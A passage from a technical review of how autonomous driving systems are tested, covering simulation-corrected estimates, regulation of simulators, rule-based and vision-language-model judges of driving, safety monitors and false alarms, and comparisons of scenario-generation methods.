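where β is a number that sets how strongly the simulation corrects the road result. Suppose the average smallest gap in 100 road tests is 10 m, and the simulator gives 9.5 m for the same 100 scenes. In 10,000 other scenes it gives an average of 9 m. The 100 scenes were evidently a little easier than usual, so with β = 1 the estimate is 10 − 9.5 + 9 = 9.5 m. The simulator's own error of half a metre cancels out, because it affects both simulated averages.

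With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(*F*) / *n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k* / (*k* + *n*))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. When simulated runs are plentiful, *k* / (*k* + *n*) is close to 1, and the variance falls by the factor 1 − ρ². For ρ = 0.5 this is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and for ρ = 0.9 it is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The margin of error shrinks with the square root, so it falls by 13% in the first case and 56% in the second.

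| Correlation | Variance left with unlimited simulation | Road tests that match 100 without simulation | The same with only five extra simulated runs per road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 | 33 |
| 0.995 | 1% | 1 | 18 |

A simulator whose results correlate weakly with road results therefore saves few road tests, no matter how many runs it produces. In the pedestrian example above, the totals matched exactly, but the correlation is only 0.17, so even unlimited simulation would cut the variance by just 3%.

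Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives and simulated reconstructions of them, all with the same driving policy. At intersections, they used 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%. The estimate changed from 10.6 ± 2.0 to 9.6 ± 0.8, presumably in metres. Road tests alone would have needed 807 drives for the same precision. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance of the closest distance fell by 69.5%. The variance of the distance from the lane centre fell by 81.7% at intersections and 74.3% on curves.

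These are the strongest published figures here for agreement between simulated and real driving, but they may overstate the simulator's accuracy. When the same software drives through a copy of the same scene, the closest distance depends largely on where the other vehicles were in the recording. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the scene rather than from how accurately the simulator reproduces the car's behaviour. The simulator also reconstructed recorded scenes, so the result does not apply to a world model that generates new ones.

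Correlations can be much lower. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop tests, which need few resources, to predict closed-loop results in a simulator. The correlation was about 0.43 for whether time to collision fell below one second at intersections, which could cut the variance by at most 18%. A small network that also used other scores and features of the scene improved such predictions, raising the largest variance reduction at intersections from 22% to 35%. In tests of a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

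The method also assumes that the road tests and the simulated runs are random samples of the same kind of driving, so a tester cannot use deliberately dangerous scenarios as the extra runs. If the average gap in those scenarios were 3 m, the estimate in the example above would drop to 10 − 9.5 + 3 = 3.5 m, which would not be a valid estimate of the gap in ordinary traffic.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate only averages, although safety often depends on the worst cases. Crashes are particularly difficult to estimate because 138 drives will probably include none, and without real crashes nobody can calculate how well simulated crashes correlate with them. The technique can make a company's estimates of gaps and lane-keeping more precise, but rare events still require the enormous distances that RAND calculated.

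### Assurance and regulation

A simulation that agrees with reality under tested conditions may not agree when the conditions change. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) of the University of York distinguishes between predicting what usually happens and justifying confidence that a system will remain safe. A world model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what a drop in visibility causes when everything else stays the same.

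The traffic light that GAIA-2 turned green for a car pulling away illustrates the difference. Green lights and cars pulling away do occur together in the training videos, but the car does not cause the light to change. Zou also notes that the simulator, the perception software and the written safety argument may be based on different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. For instance, light fog might count as normal in the simulator, while the safety argument depends on the car never driving in it. Zou's concerns are about world models in general and are not based on a test of any driving simulator.

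Regulators already accept simulation as evidence, provided that the manufacturer can show it is credible. EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in 2022 for the approval of fully automated vehicles, assesses five properties of a simulation toolchain, as does UN guidance on testing such vehicles:

| Property | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do and what risks come with using it |
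| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | That trained people run it under a controlled process |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the tests and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive |

The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions, known limits and data sources, compare its results with those of physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Paired tests can provide much of the evidence on the simulator's accuracy.

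Correctness is harder to show for a world model than for a conventional simulator. An engineer can check a conventional simulator's braking equation, but GAIA-3 has no such equation, only 15 billion learned weights. The 2022 EU text predates Wayve's first GAIA model, from 2023, and sets no separate criteria for simulators that generate their own scenes. Oefinger and colleagues find the same gap in the established methods for assessing simulators, which assume a simulator built on physics. They note that a 2024 white paper from the engineering association IEEE mentions world models as an emerging technology but gives no criteria for accepting their results. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model in safety-critical use.

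A manufacturer that wants to use a world model as evidence therefore has to do most of the validation itself, and that validation applies only to the versions it tested. Wayve replaced GAIA-3 with GAIA-4 after about eight months, so any paired tests of the old model would have to be repeated with the new one.

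## Judging whether the car drove safely

Even when a simulation matches the road, a person or a program has to decide whether the ADS passed. The language models that check whether a scenario is realistic assess only the event, while a test oracle has to assess what the ADS did in it. Good driving sometimes requires breaking a rule. Few passengers would think a car drove well if it waited behind a broken-down van for ten minutes to avoid leaving its lane.

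Fixed rules measure distances and speeds exactly but do not account for why a car moved over. VLMs can look for the reason, so researchers have begun to use them to judge safety, either alone or with the rules.

### A score made of fixed rules

Many recent studies rate planners by the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the version used in NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along this path in a simple top-down simulation and calculates nine sub-scores:

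| Sub-score | What it checks | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| DDC | The car follows the lane's direction of travel | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| TLC | The car obeys traffic lights | 0 or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| EP | Progress along the route | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
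| TTC | Time to collision stays within the limit | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 |
| LK | The car keeps to its lane | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |
| HC | The plan continues the car's earlier motion smoothly | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |
| EC | Successive plans agree where they overlap | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |

*DriveWLA* (2026) writes out the formula in full:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

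Because of the multiplication, a path that runs a red light scores zero, however smooth it is. A fault in the second group takes away only its share of the 16 points. Progress is the distance covered divided by the distance a rule-based reference planner would cover, capped at 1. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds.

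Suppose a delivery van stopped at the kerb blocks part of the lane. Path A moves 0.8 m to the left for three seconds and passes the van at normal speed. Path B stays in the centre of the lane and slows down behind the van, covering 70% of the reference distance. Both paths are otherwise perfect.

Path A: (5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 14 / 16 = 0.875

Path B: (5 × 0.7 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 14.5 / 16 = 0.906

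EPDMS gives a higher score to the path that gets stuck behind the van. It would do so whenever path B covered more than 60% of the reference distance, because perfect lane keeping counts the same as 40% of the progress score.

Cao and colleagues added a filter to prevent some of these results. If the recorded human driver also scored zero on a sub-score other than EC, the planner receives full marks for it. If that driver moved around the van, path A's score therefore rises to 1.0 and path A wins. The problem remains if the driver waited, or if the tester turns the filter off. They acknowledge that the filter may also hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes too.

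Cao and colleagues tested their method on 83 planners, scoring each one on recorded scenes and on reconstructed views from nearby positions. The scores explained 80% of the variation in the planners' closed-loop results in another simulator, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. They left out lane keeping, traffic lights and EC because the other simulator did not support them, so the test does not show whether lane keeping has the right weight. They also do not claim that the score predicts performance on the road.

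The result can also depend on the software installed on the tester's computer. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored a planner that drives straight ahead and ignores all other traffic. With one combination of software libraries, it scored 79.6 out of 100, while a replay of the human driver scored 74.0. A numerical fault had sent nearly all the simulated paths, including the human's, kilometres off the road. Because the human path had failed too, the filter did not penalise the planner. When the researchers calculated the motion directly from the planned positions, the planner scored 13.3 and the human replay 88.9.

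Wei and colleagues cannot tell how many published scores have this fault, because few studies report the library versions they used. Testers can check for it by always including a planner that receives no information about traffic. If that planner beats planners that do, the score is not measuring how well planners respond to other road users. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores from before and after a correction to the human filter.

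### A VLM that compares two paths

Without the filter, the human drivers recorded for NAVSIM average only 0.90 on the benchmark's test scenes, losing marks mainly for progress and lane keeping. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, took this as evidence that EPDMS ignores context. They trained a VLM to choose the better of two possible paths through a scene.

Their dataset has 5,730 pairs, each with the path the human drove and a path from a fixed library. In 3,289 pairs, one path keeps to its lane better and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 2,441, the paths differ only in progress, and the human's is slower. The researchers used 4,564 pairs for training and 1,166 for testing.

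DriveCritic receives a wide image from three front cameras, top-down maps showing the two paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and each path's scores for progress and lane keeping. It is based on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion weights, and was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from 1,100 pairs for which GPT-5, given the correct choice, had written out the reasoning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model judged the training pairs by itself and was rewarded for each correct choice and for using the required format. Reinforcement learning without the first stage did not help, and accuracy was 46.4%.

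| Judge | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL without further training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic after the first stage | 64.5% |
| Image classifier trained on the same dataset | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic after both stages | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human-driven path | 78.2% |

The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the published counts. The human path was preferred in 608 of the 663 test pairs that involve lane keeping and in 304 of the 503 that differ only in progress, for a total of 912 out of 1,166. A judge that had only learned to recognise human driving could therefore have scored higher than DriveCritic.

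The training labels would have encouraged this shortcut, because Song and colleagues automatically marked the human path as better in all 2,626 training pairs that involve lane keeping. GPT-5 labelled the rest. But the image classifier was trained on the same labels and reached only 64.8%, so the human path may not be easy to recognise. The best check would be DriveCritic's accuracy on the 254 test pairs in which the library path was better, because always choosing the human path would score zero on them. Song and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

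EPDMS also scored low partly because of how the pairs were chosen. When two paths differ only in progress, EPDMS must score the faster one higher, so it was bound to be wrong in the 304 progress-only pairs where the slower human path was better. The 41.4% measures its performance on scenes selected to expose its weaknesses, not on ordinary driving.

One author labelled the entire test set and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. This kept the labels consistent, but nobody measured how often a second expert would have agreed. The written guideline may matter as much as the model. GPT-5 agreed with the verified labels 82% of the time when its instructions were drawn from the annotator's guideline for progress-only pairs, compared with 55.2% with the general prompt. The two figures may not cover the same pairs, but a team should try a clear guideline before training its own judge.

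DriveCritic also changed its mind in 18.2% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. Its accuracy was 76.0% in one order and 76.5% in the other. In every pair where the choice changed, exactly one of the two answers was right, so the share it got right both times is

(76.0 + 76.5 − 18.2) / 2 = 67%

A tester can use this by asking about each pair twice and sending any pair with differing answers to a person. DriveCritic was right on about 82% of the pairs where it gave the same answer both times.

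### A VLM that chooses which rules apply

DriveCritic can rank two paths but can't determine whether either is good enough. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to decide which rules make sense in a scene, then use those rules to measure the driving. Two of the researchers had also worked on DriveCritic.

The VLM receives four frames from a clip, each with a front camera view and a top-down map, and labels seven criteria as "Useful" or "Questionable". A program then calculates the scores and combines them:

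Score = ∏(*g s* + 1 − *g*) × Σ(*g w s*) / Σ(*g w*)

where *s* is a rule's score, *w* is its weight, and *g* is 1 if the VLM considers the rule useful and 0 if it does not. The product covers collisions, the drivable area and the direction of travel, and the sums cover the other criteria. In the example of the delivery van, the VLM should switch off lane keeping. With the other EPDMS weights unchanged, path A scores 14 / 14 = 1.0 and path B scores 12.5 / 14 = 0.89, so the sensible path wins.

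To train the model, Sun and colleagues selected recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on at least one rule. Annotators labelled 10,732 segments as reasonable or unreasonable driving, which gave 33,577 two-second samples. If annotators considered a segment reasonable but it had scored badly on a rule, the model learned to switch that rule off. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on pairs of paths from the DriveCritic dataset.

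The main test used 1,083 samples, of which 23.3% showed unreasonable driving. The researchers measured performance by area under the curve (AUC), which here is the percentage chance that a random reasonable sample scores higher than a random unreasonable one. Guessing would give 50. EPDMS scored 57.67 and DriveJudge scored 78.90.

AUC is more informative than accuracy for this task. GPT-5.4 classified up to 76.71% of the samples correctly, but labeling every sample reasonable would have achieved 76.7%. Its AUC was 48.59, slightly below the 50 expected from random guessing.

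A comparison of several versions shows why the combination helps:

| Version | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| VLM gives the score itself | 50.06 | 68.67 |
| VLM chooses the rules (DriveJudge, 2 billion weights) | 56.13 | 77.95 |
| Simple classifier gives the score itself | – | 58.39 |
| Simple classifier chooses the rules | – | 55.11 |

VLMs are poor at judging exact positions. In one example, when a VLM scored a clip directly, it missed that the car had left its lane during a left turn. A program can detect this from coordinates, but the rules it applies cannot distinguish a construction zone from an empty road. Having the VLM choose the rules and the program check them added about nine points after training. The simple classifier gained nothing from the rules, so the rules help only if the model understands the scene well enough to choose among them.

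DriveJudge also did better than DriveCritic at choosing between two paths, scoring 82.83% against 76.33%. Always choosing the human path would have scored 70.53%, well below DriveJudge. But Sun and colleagues had first removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as too ambiguous. The human path was the correct answer in all 304, since it was correct in 912 of the original pairs and 608 of the remaining 862.

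This is also the number of progress-only pairs that the human path had won. If those were the pairs removed, the faster path wins every remaining progress-only pair, and a score that rewards progress will get them right without considering the context. Sun and colleagues say they removed pairs in which both paths were equally good, such as creeping forward and standing still. That is a fair reason, but removing them made the test easier for any score with a progress term. Their figures for GPT-5 and the image classifier are identical to those in the DriveCritic paper, so they may come from the original, larger set.

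Sun and colleagues used DriveJudge to score eight versions of recent planners, and each scored 0.06 to 0.07 higher than under EPDMS. They conclude that EPDMS scores reasonable driving too low, although a judge that was too lenient would also raise every score. Only third and fourth place swapped in the ranking, so DriveJudge is more useful for judging individual clips than for choosing between these planners.

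A dangerous weakness of the design is that the VLM can also switch off the collision rule. Under the prompt, collisions and TTC should always count, but the formula does not enforce this. If the VLM labels the collision check as questionable, a path that hits a pedestrian gets no penalty for the collision. The training labels allow this too, since they switch off any rule that gives a low score to a drive people considered reasonable. A tester should fix the collision and TTC criteria at "Useful" and let the VLM switch off only the others. The seven criteria also lack a separate check for traffic lights, even though the dataset includes a car running a red light. All the experiments were open-loop.

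### Verdicts that ignore the image

A VLM can give a sensible-sounding verdict without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on questions about driving scenes, first with the images and then with the images blacked out. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33% right.

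| | With the image | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did no worse without the image, but Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that Qwen2-VL did rely on the image. A model can often guess an object's movement without the image because the questions stated which camera had seen the object and where it was in the frame. Guessing is also easier because most cars are going straight. In the dataset the researchers took their questions from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement, so they rebalanced the answers for their benchmark.

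The problem was hard to detect from the models' explanations. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade longer answers about predictions and plans, GPT-4o's answers kept about 95% of their score even when the images were black. A well-written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. Xie and colleagues also found that models expressed more doubt when the question mentioned that the image was damaged, so testers can ask the model whether the image is good enough before asking for a verdict.

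These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer evidence is similar. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open models on nearly 27,000 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The models gave confident driving advice even when the image was blank, and they did little better than chance on questions containing "not".

Models with similar overall accuracy also made different kinds of mistakes. On questions about bad weather, InternVL3 was right 75.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL, the model behind DriveCritic, 76.2%. But InternVL3 got 85.8% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and only 67.4% when it was "no". Qwen2.5-VL was slightly better when the answer was "no", with 79.0% against 72.8% for "yes". If a tester asks a model like InternVL3 "Was this manoeuvre safe?", its bias towards "yes" will let dangerous driving pass, while asking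 "Was this manoeuvre dangerous?" will cause false alarms. All six models are small, with 2 to 8 billion weights, so the largest models of 2026 may do better.

Before relying on a VLM as a judge, a team can test it on the team's own clips with the images blacked out, or with only the important part hidden, such as the pedestrian. If the judge gives the same confident verdict with and without the visual evidence, it is probably guessing. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this idea in matched questions that include or remove the visual evidence needed to answer them.

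### Missed dangers and false alarms

A judge that gives a probability also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to limit future ones. The monitor takes one camera frame with the planned path drawn on it and predicts whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

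The researchers first train a small classifier on the VLM's internal state to estimate the probability *p* that the path is unsafe. They then take a separate set of frames in which the path really did lead to a collision, calculate 1 − *p* for each and sort the results. If there are *n* such frames and the tester accepts a miss rate α, the threshold is the value at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

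where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 frames and α = 10%, this is the 90th value. If that value is 0.93, the monitor raises an alarm whenever *p* is at least 0.07. The full method also gives more weight to past frames that resemble the new one.

Marques and colleagues tested the monitor on 15,321 frames from simulated scenarios in CARLA, of which 2,489 were unsafe. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of frames:

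| Model | Unsafe frames caught | Unsafe frames missed | False alarms in 12,832 safe frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, uncalibrated | 114 (4.6%) | 2,375 | 38 (0.3%) |
| Qwen3-VL, calibrated | 2,230 (89.6%) | 259 | 6,647 (51.8%) |
| Cosmos-Reason2, uncalibrated | 973 (39.1%) | 1,516 | 244 (1.9%) |
| Cosmos-Reason2, calibrated | 2,200 (88.4%) | 289 | 5,710 (44.5%) |

Calibration brought both models close to the target of catching 90% of unsafe frames, but they also raised false alarms in about half of the safe ones. A simpler version of the Qwen monitor, with one fixed threshold for all unsafe frames, caught 77.5% of them and raised false alarms in 27.7% of safe frames. Conformal prediction lets the tester choose what share of unsafe frames the monitor misses, but it cannot make a weak model much better at telling safe frames from unsafe ones.

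The method also gives a frame both labels, "safe" and "unsafe", when it cannot rule out either. With Qwen, this happened in 37.6% of frames, which a tester could send to a slower check. The guarantee on missed dangers strictly holds only if the new frames are like the calibration frames. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not meet this condition, because frames from the same drive resemble each other and the test scenarios were new.

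False alarms are an even greater problem in ordinary driving, where danger is rare. Suppose one clip in 1,000 is unsafe, and a judge catches 90% of unsafe clips and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 clips there are 100 unsafe ones, of which it catches 90. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe clips, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

At 30 seconds per clip, a person would need about 42 hours to find the 90 real cases. The same judge is much more useful when more of the clips are unsafe:

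| Share of clips that are unsafe | Real alarms in 100,000 clips | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

A judge may therefore work well on scenarios designed to be dangerous but overwhelm its users with false alarms when it screens a fleet's daily recordings, as Waymo's Critic does. Published tests tend to have a share of unsafe cases similar to that in the last row. About 16% of the frames in the CARLA test were unsafe, as were 23% of the samples in DriveJudge's test. If one clip in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one in 580 of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms would be real. A monitor that detected 90% of unsafe clips would need a false alarm rate of no more than 0.09% for half its alarms to be real.

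### Dividing the verdicts

No study has tested a complete division of work between rules, VLMs and people. The results above support something like this:

| Question | Who should judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car hit something, leave the road or run a red light? | Rule | The simulator knows the positions and the state of the light |
| Were TTC and the braking distance sufficient? | Rule | The answer depends on exact measurements |
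| Did the car have a good reason to leave its lane or slow down? | VLM, with rules measuring how far and for how long | The reason is often visible only in the image |
| Did the car respond properly to roadworks or a police officer's signals? | VLM first, then a person | Few rules cover such cases, and the VLM may guess |
| Was the speed "reasonable or prudent"? | Person | The law gives no number |
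| Was the ADS to blame for a collision? | Person, with a replay using a model of a competent driver | The answer depends on which standard of driving applies |

Rules are reliable only if their input is accurate, so a collision rule can be as wrong as a VLM when a program has to estimate the vehicles' positions from generated video.

A VLM's "safe" verdict should never override a collision or a dangerously low TTC found by the rules. If the VLM's verdict and the rules conflict over such an event, a person should look at the clip. People should also review some passed clips, although a random sample will reveal few misses. In the example with one unsafe clip in 1,000, only about one in 9,500 passed clips is unsafe.

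A team can check the judge more efficiently by mixing in clips that experts have already labeled unsafe and counting how many it flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for clips of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The team needs to repeat this check whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the simulator.

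## Measuring whether more unsafe behaviour was found

Once a test team can judge each run, it can count the failures a testing method finds. The count means little on its own, because almost any method will cause crashes if it runs long enough against a weak driving system. To learn whether a foundation model helps, the team has to compare its count with those of other methods under the same conditions.

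### A fair comparison

Every method should test the same version of the ADS in the same simulator, with the same map, the same number of other vehicles and the same test oracle. Each should also get the same budget, which should cover simulations, model calls, training and scripts that fail to run. Counting only the simulations favours language models, since a model can take longer to edit a scenario than the simulator takes to run it. The budget should also include any time engineers spend correcting scripts or writing examples for the prompt.

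The team also needs several baselines. Random scenarios show how many failures turn up without any guidance. A search-based method, such as a genetic algorithm, shows what the team could achieve without a language model. Scenarios written by test engineers for the same driving function show whether the model finds anything the engineers missed.

One run of each method is not enough because genetic algorithms and many language-model methods build on their earlier results, so one lucky discovery can lead to dozens of similar crashes. The team should repeat the whole search, perhaps ten times from different starting points, and compare the totals.

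Pairing test cases makes a comparison more precise. *ReactBench-AD* evaluates each driving model on a real scene and on a copy that differs only in the pixels of one inserted object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path comes from the object. It calculates 95% intervals from the pairs and finds that leaving out unavoidable crashes barely changes the results. Testers can similarly start every method from the same scenarios and compare the outcomes scenario by scenario.

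### An example with 45 and 30 collisions

Suppose a new method causes 45 collisions in 300 runs and a baseline causes 30 in another 300. The rates are 15% and 10%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 300 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the true difference could be zero. The team would need about 680 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference. Even that estimate assumes independent runs, which a search does not produce.

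The ranking can also reverse once the team removes unavoidable crashes and repeats:

| | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 300 runs | 45 | 30 |
| Avoidable collisions | 36 | 27 |
| Distinct failures among them | 8 | 13 |
| Distinct failures that the other method missed | 3 | 8 |

The new method may have found one weakness, such as late braking for cars that pull out from the right, and triggered it 25 times. It still found three failures that the baseline missed, so the team might use both methods.

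### Deciding which failures are distinct

Two collisions can look alike but have different causes. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one car that was accelerating before it crashed, which was clearly wrong, and another that was already trying to slow down.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a failure has the expected cause. Six language models wrote variants of 30 failures that the search tool DriveFuzz had found in Autoware. The variants were meant to fail for the same reason as the originals, and engineers could use such variants to check a repair. Bug2Scenario gives the model a description of the cause, for example that a vehicle partly blocks the route and the planner does not slow down. A simpler baseline gives the model only a summary of the scenario and a label such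 as "collision".

Each method produced 180 scenarios. With Bug2Scenario, 94 led to a failure of some kind, and reviewers confirmed the original cause in 65. With the baseline, 87 led to a failure, and reviewers confirmed the original cause in 53. The difference between 65 and 53 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). Bug2Scenario had a clearer lead, 99 to 80, when reviewers included partial matches (p = 0.011). Both tests treat the 180 pairs of scenarios as independent, but the pairs come from only 30 failures, so the real uncertainty is greater.

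Automatic measures can also count repeats as new failures. Ghazal and colleagues describe each scenario by the positions and speeds of two other cars at six moments, and group the speeds in steps of 10 mph. If a car drives at 31 mph instead of 29 mph at one of those moments, the crash counts as a new "failure cluster". Their method found about 404 clusters per run, compared with about 246 for a genetic algorithm. But their method caused only about 408 collisions per run, so nearly every collision counted as distinct, whatever its cause.

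A more reliable method is to group crashes by what happened beforehand, then have engineers replay a few from each group and trace the fault. The engineers should not know which testing method produced each crash. If one repair removes the failures in two groups, the groups probably share a cause and should count as one.

### Language models against search-based testing

Ghazal and colleagues' study is the most direct comparison, because their language models and the genetic algorithm, PAFOT, place vehicles on the same grid around the tested car. A small language model writes the scenarios, and a larger one gives it advice when progress stalls. The researchers ran each method ten times against CARLA's built-in autopilot, at two speeds:

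| | Language models, 60 mph | PAFOT, 60 mph | Language models, 48 mph | PAFOT, 48 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that end in a collision | 91.1% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time from start to collision | 17.4 s | 22.4 s | 19.2 s | 25.0 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 128 | 162 | 145 | 197 |
| Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios | 37 | 24 | 73 | 25 |

The language models lead on every measure except collisions per simulated hour, and PAFOT's figures for that measure are doubtful. If PAFOT takes 25 seconds on average to cause a crash, it can cause at most about 144 per simulated hour (3,600 / 25), but the paper reports 197. The language models' lead in avoidable collisions is clear at 48 mph, but at 60 mph their results varied so much between runs that the lead could be due to chance. The study covers one map and two other vehicles, and it does not report what the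 model calls cost or how long they took.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its tool, SLaFE, with six older search tools on Apollo 7.0. SLaFE uses GPT-4o mini to turn traffic laws into constraints, and an evolutionary algorithm then searches for scenarios in which Apollo breaks those laws. With three CPU hours for each method, SLaFE found violations of all ten chosen laws, VioHawk found violations of nine, and the other tools found violations of at most three each.

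SLaFE took an average of 5.1 minutes per law to find violations, and VioHawk took 9.0 minutes. The times for individual laws are not comparable because SLaFE works on all the laws together, and Liu and colleagues measured the time to each violation from the previous one. The total times are a more useful comparison. SLaFE needed about 51 minutes for ten laws, and VioHawk would need about 81 minutes for its nine if it worked on them one after another.

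Most of this advantage seems to come from the search algorithm, which reuses promising scenarios for similar laws. When Liu and colleagues switched off this reuse but kept the language model, SLaFE triggered nine violations at 8.6 minutes each, almost the same as VioHawk. The language model still helps to group the laws, and it saves people from designing the starting scenes by hand, which VioHawk requires.

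*ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to rate how severe and how common each traffic violation is. A separate neural network learns to generate scenarios that favour the violations with high ratings. In tests of Apollo 8.0, ROMAN triggered violations of every clause. ABLE, another learned generator, missed up to three clauses per type of junction, and the genetic search tool LawBreaker missed up to nine. ROMAN triggered 1% to 12% more violations per scenario than ABLE across the four types of junction. These figures are averages of three runs, reported without intervals.

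ROMAN also had the advantage of learning from 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker had generated. Its published training times of two to four hours do not reflect this. Chi and colleagues measured 87 seconds for simulating one scenario, so simulating all 12,800 one after another would take about 309 hours. The language model's ratings require little computation by comparison, at roughly half a million tokens for all 81 clauses.

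Search methods without language models have also improved. Tang, Cheng and colleagues' Causal-Fuzzer focuses on changing the vehicles that most affect the tested car's behaviour. On Apollo, it found an average of 98.4 different violations, compared with 42.4 for the best of three baselines, and needed 32 scenarios rather than 72 to find the first critical one. The comparison favours Causal-Fuzzer because the way it counts different violations also guides its search. But its baselines included AV-Fuzzer, which LeGEND also outperformed on types of collision, so LeGEND's result does not show that a language model is better than the best search method available.

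### PlannerForge

*PlannerForge*, published in September 2026, uses language-model agents to turn a request into a scenario with a real road layout and simulated traffic, search a database, edit scenarios, run a motion planner and adjust its settings. Of 200 requests, 165 completed every stage with a commercial model and 156 with an open one. With the commercial model, each scenario took about 126 seconds and 42,500 tokens.

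The PlannerForge paper compares its scenario generation with that of Scenario Factory 2.0, which follows fixed rules. The planner could run 193 of PlannerForge's 200 scenarios and 144 of Scenario Factory's. It crashed in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of Scenario Factory's. If these rates cover only the scenarios that ran, the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 to 21 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

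However, PlannerForge received the full request, including vehicle types, while Scenario Factory received only the name of the city. Differences in traffic may therefore explain some of the extra crashes. The other vehicles also follow fixed paths, so some collisions may not be the planner's fault.

PlannerForge takes roughly ten times as long as Scenario Factory to generate a scenario, but this matters less when testing time is included. PlannerForge needs about 22 seconds to generate a scenario and 25 seconds to test it. If Scenario Factory needs about 2 seconds to generate one and the same 25 seconds to test it, PlannerForge uses about four minutes of computing per collision and Scenario Factory uses seven or eight.

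The researchers also had PlannerForge edit 200 existing scenarios and compared the results with From Words to Collisions, an earlier language-model tool from the same group. The published averages give these costs for each new, physically valid collision:

| Edit | New collisions | Time per new collision | Tokens per new collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Words to Collisions | 16 | 10.6 min | 220,000 |
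| PlannerForge: change driving styles | 31 | 6.0 min | 156,000 |
| PlannerForge: reroute vehicles | 32 | 6.3 min | 138,000 |
| PlannerForge: add or remove vehicles | 58 | 3.6 min | 75,000 |
| PlannerForge: move the tested car's goal | 45 | 0.6 min | 32,000 |

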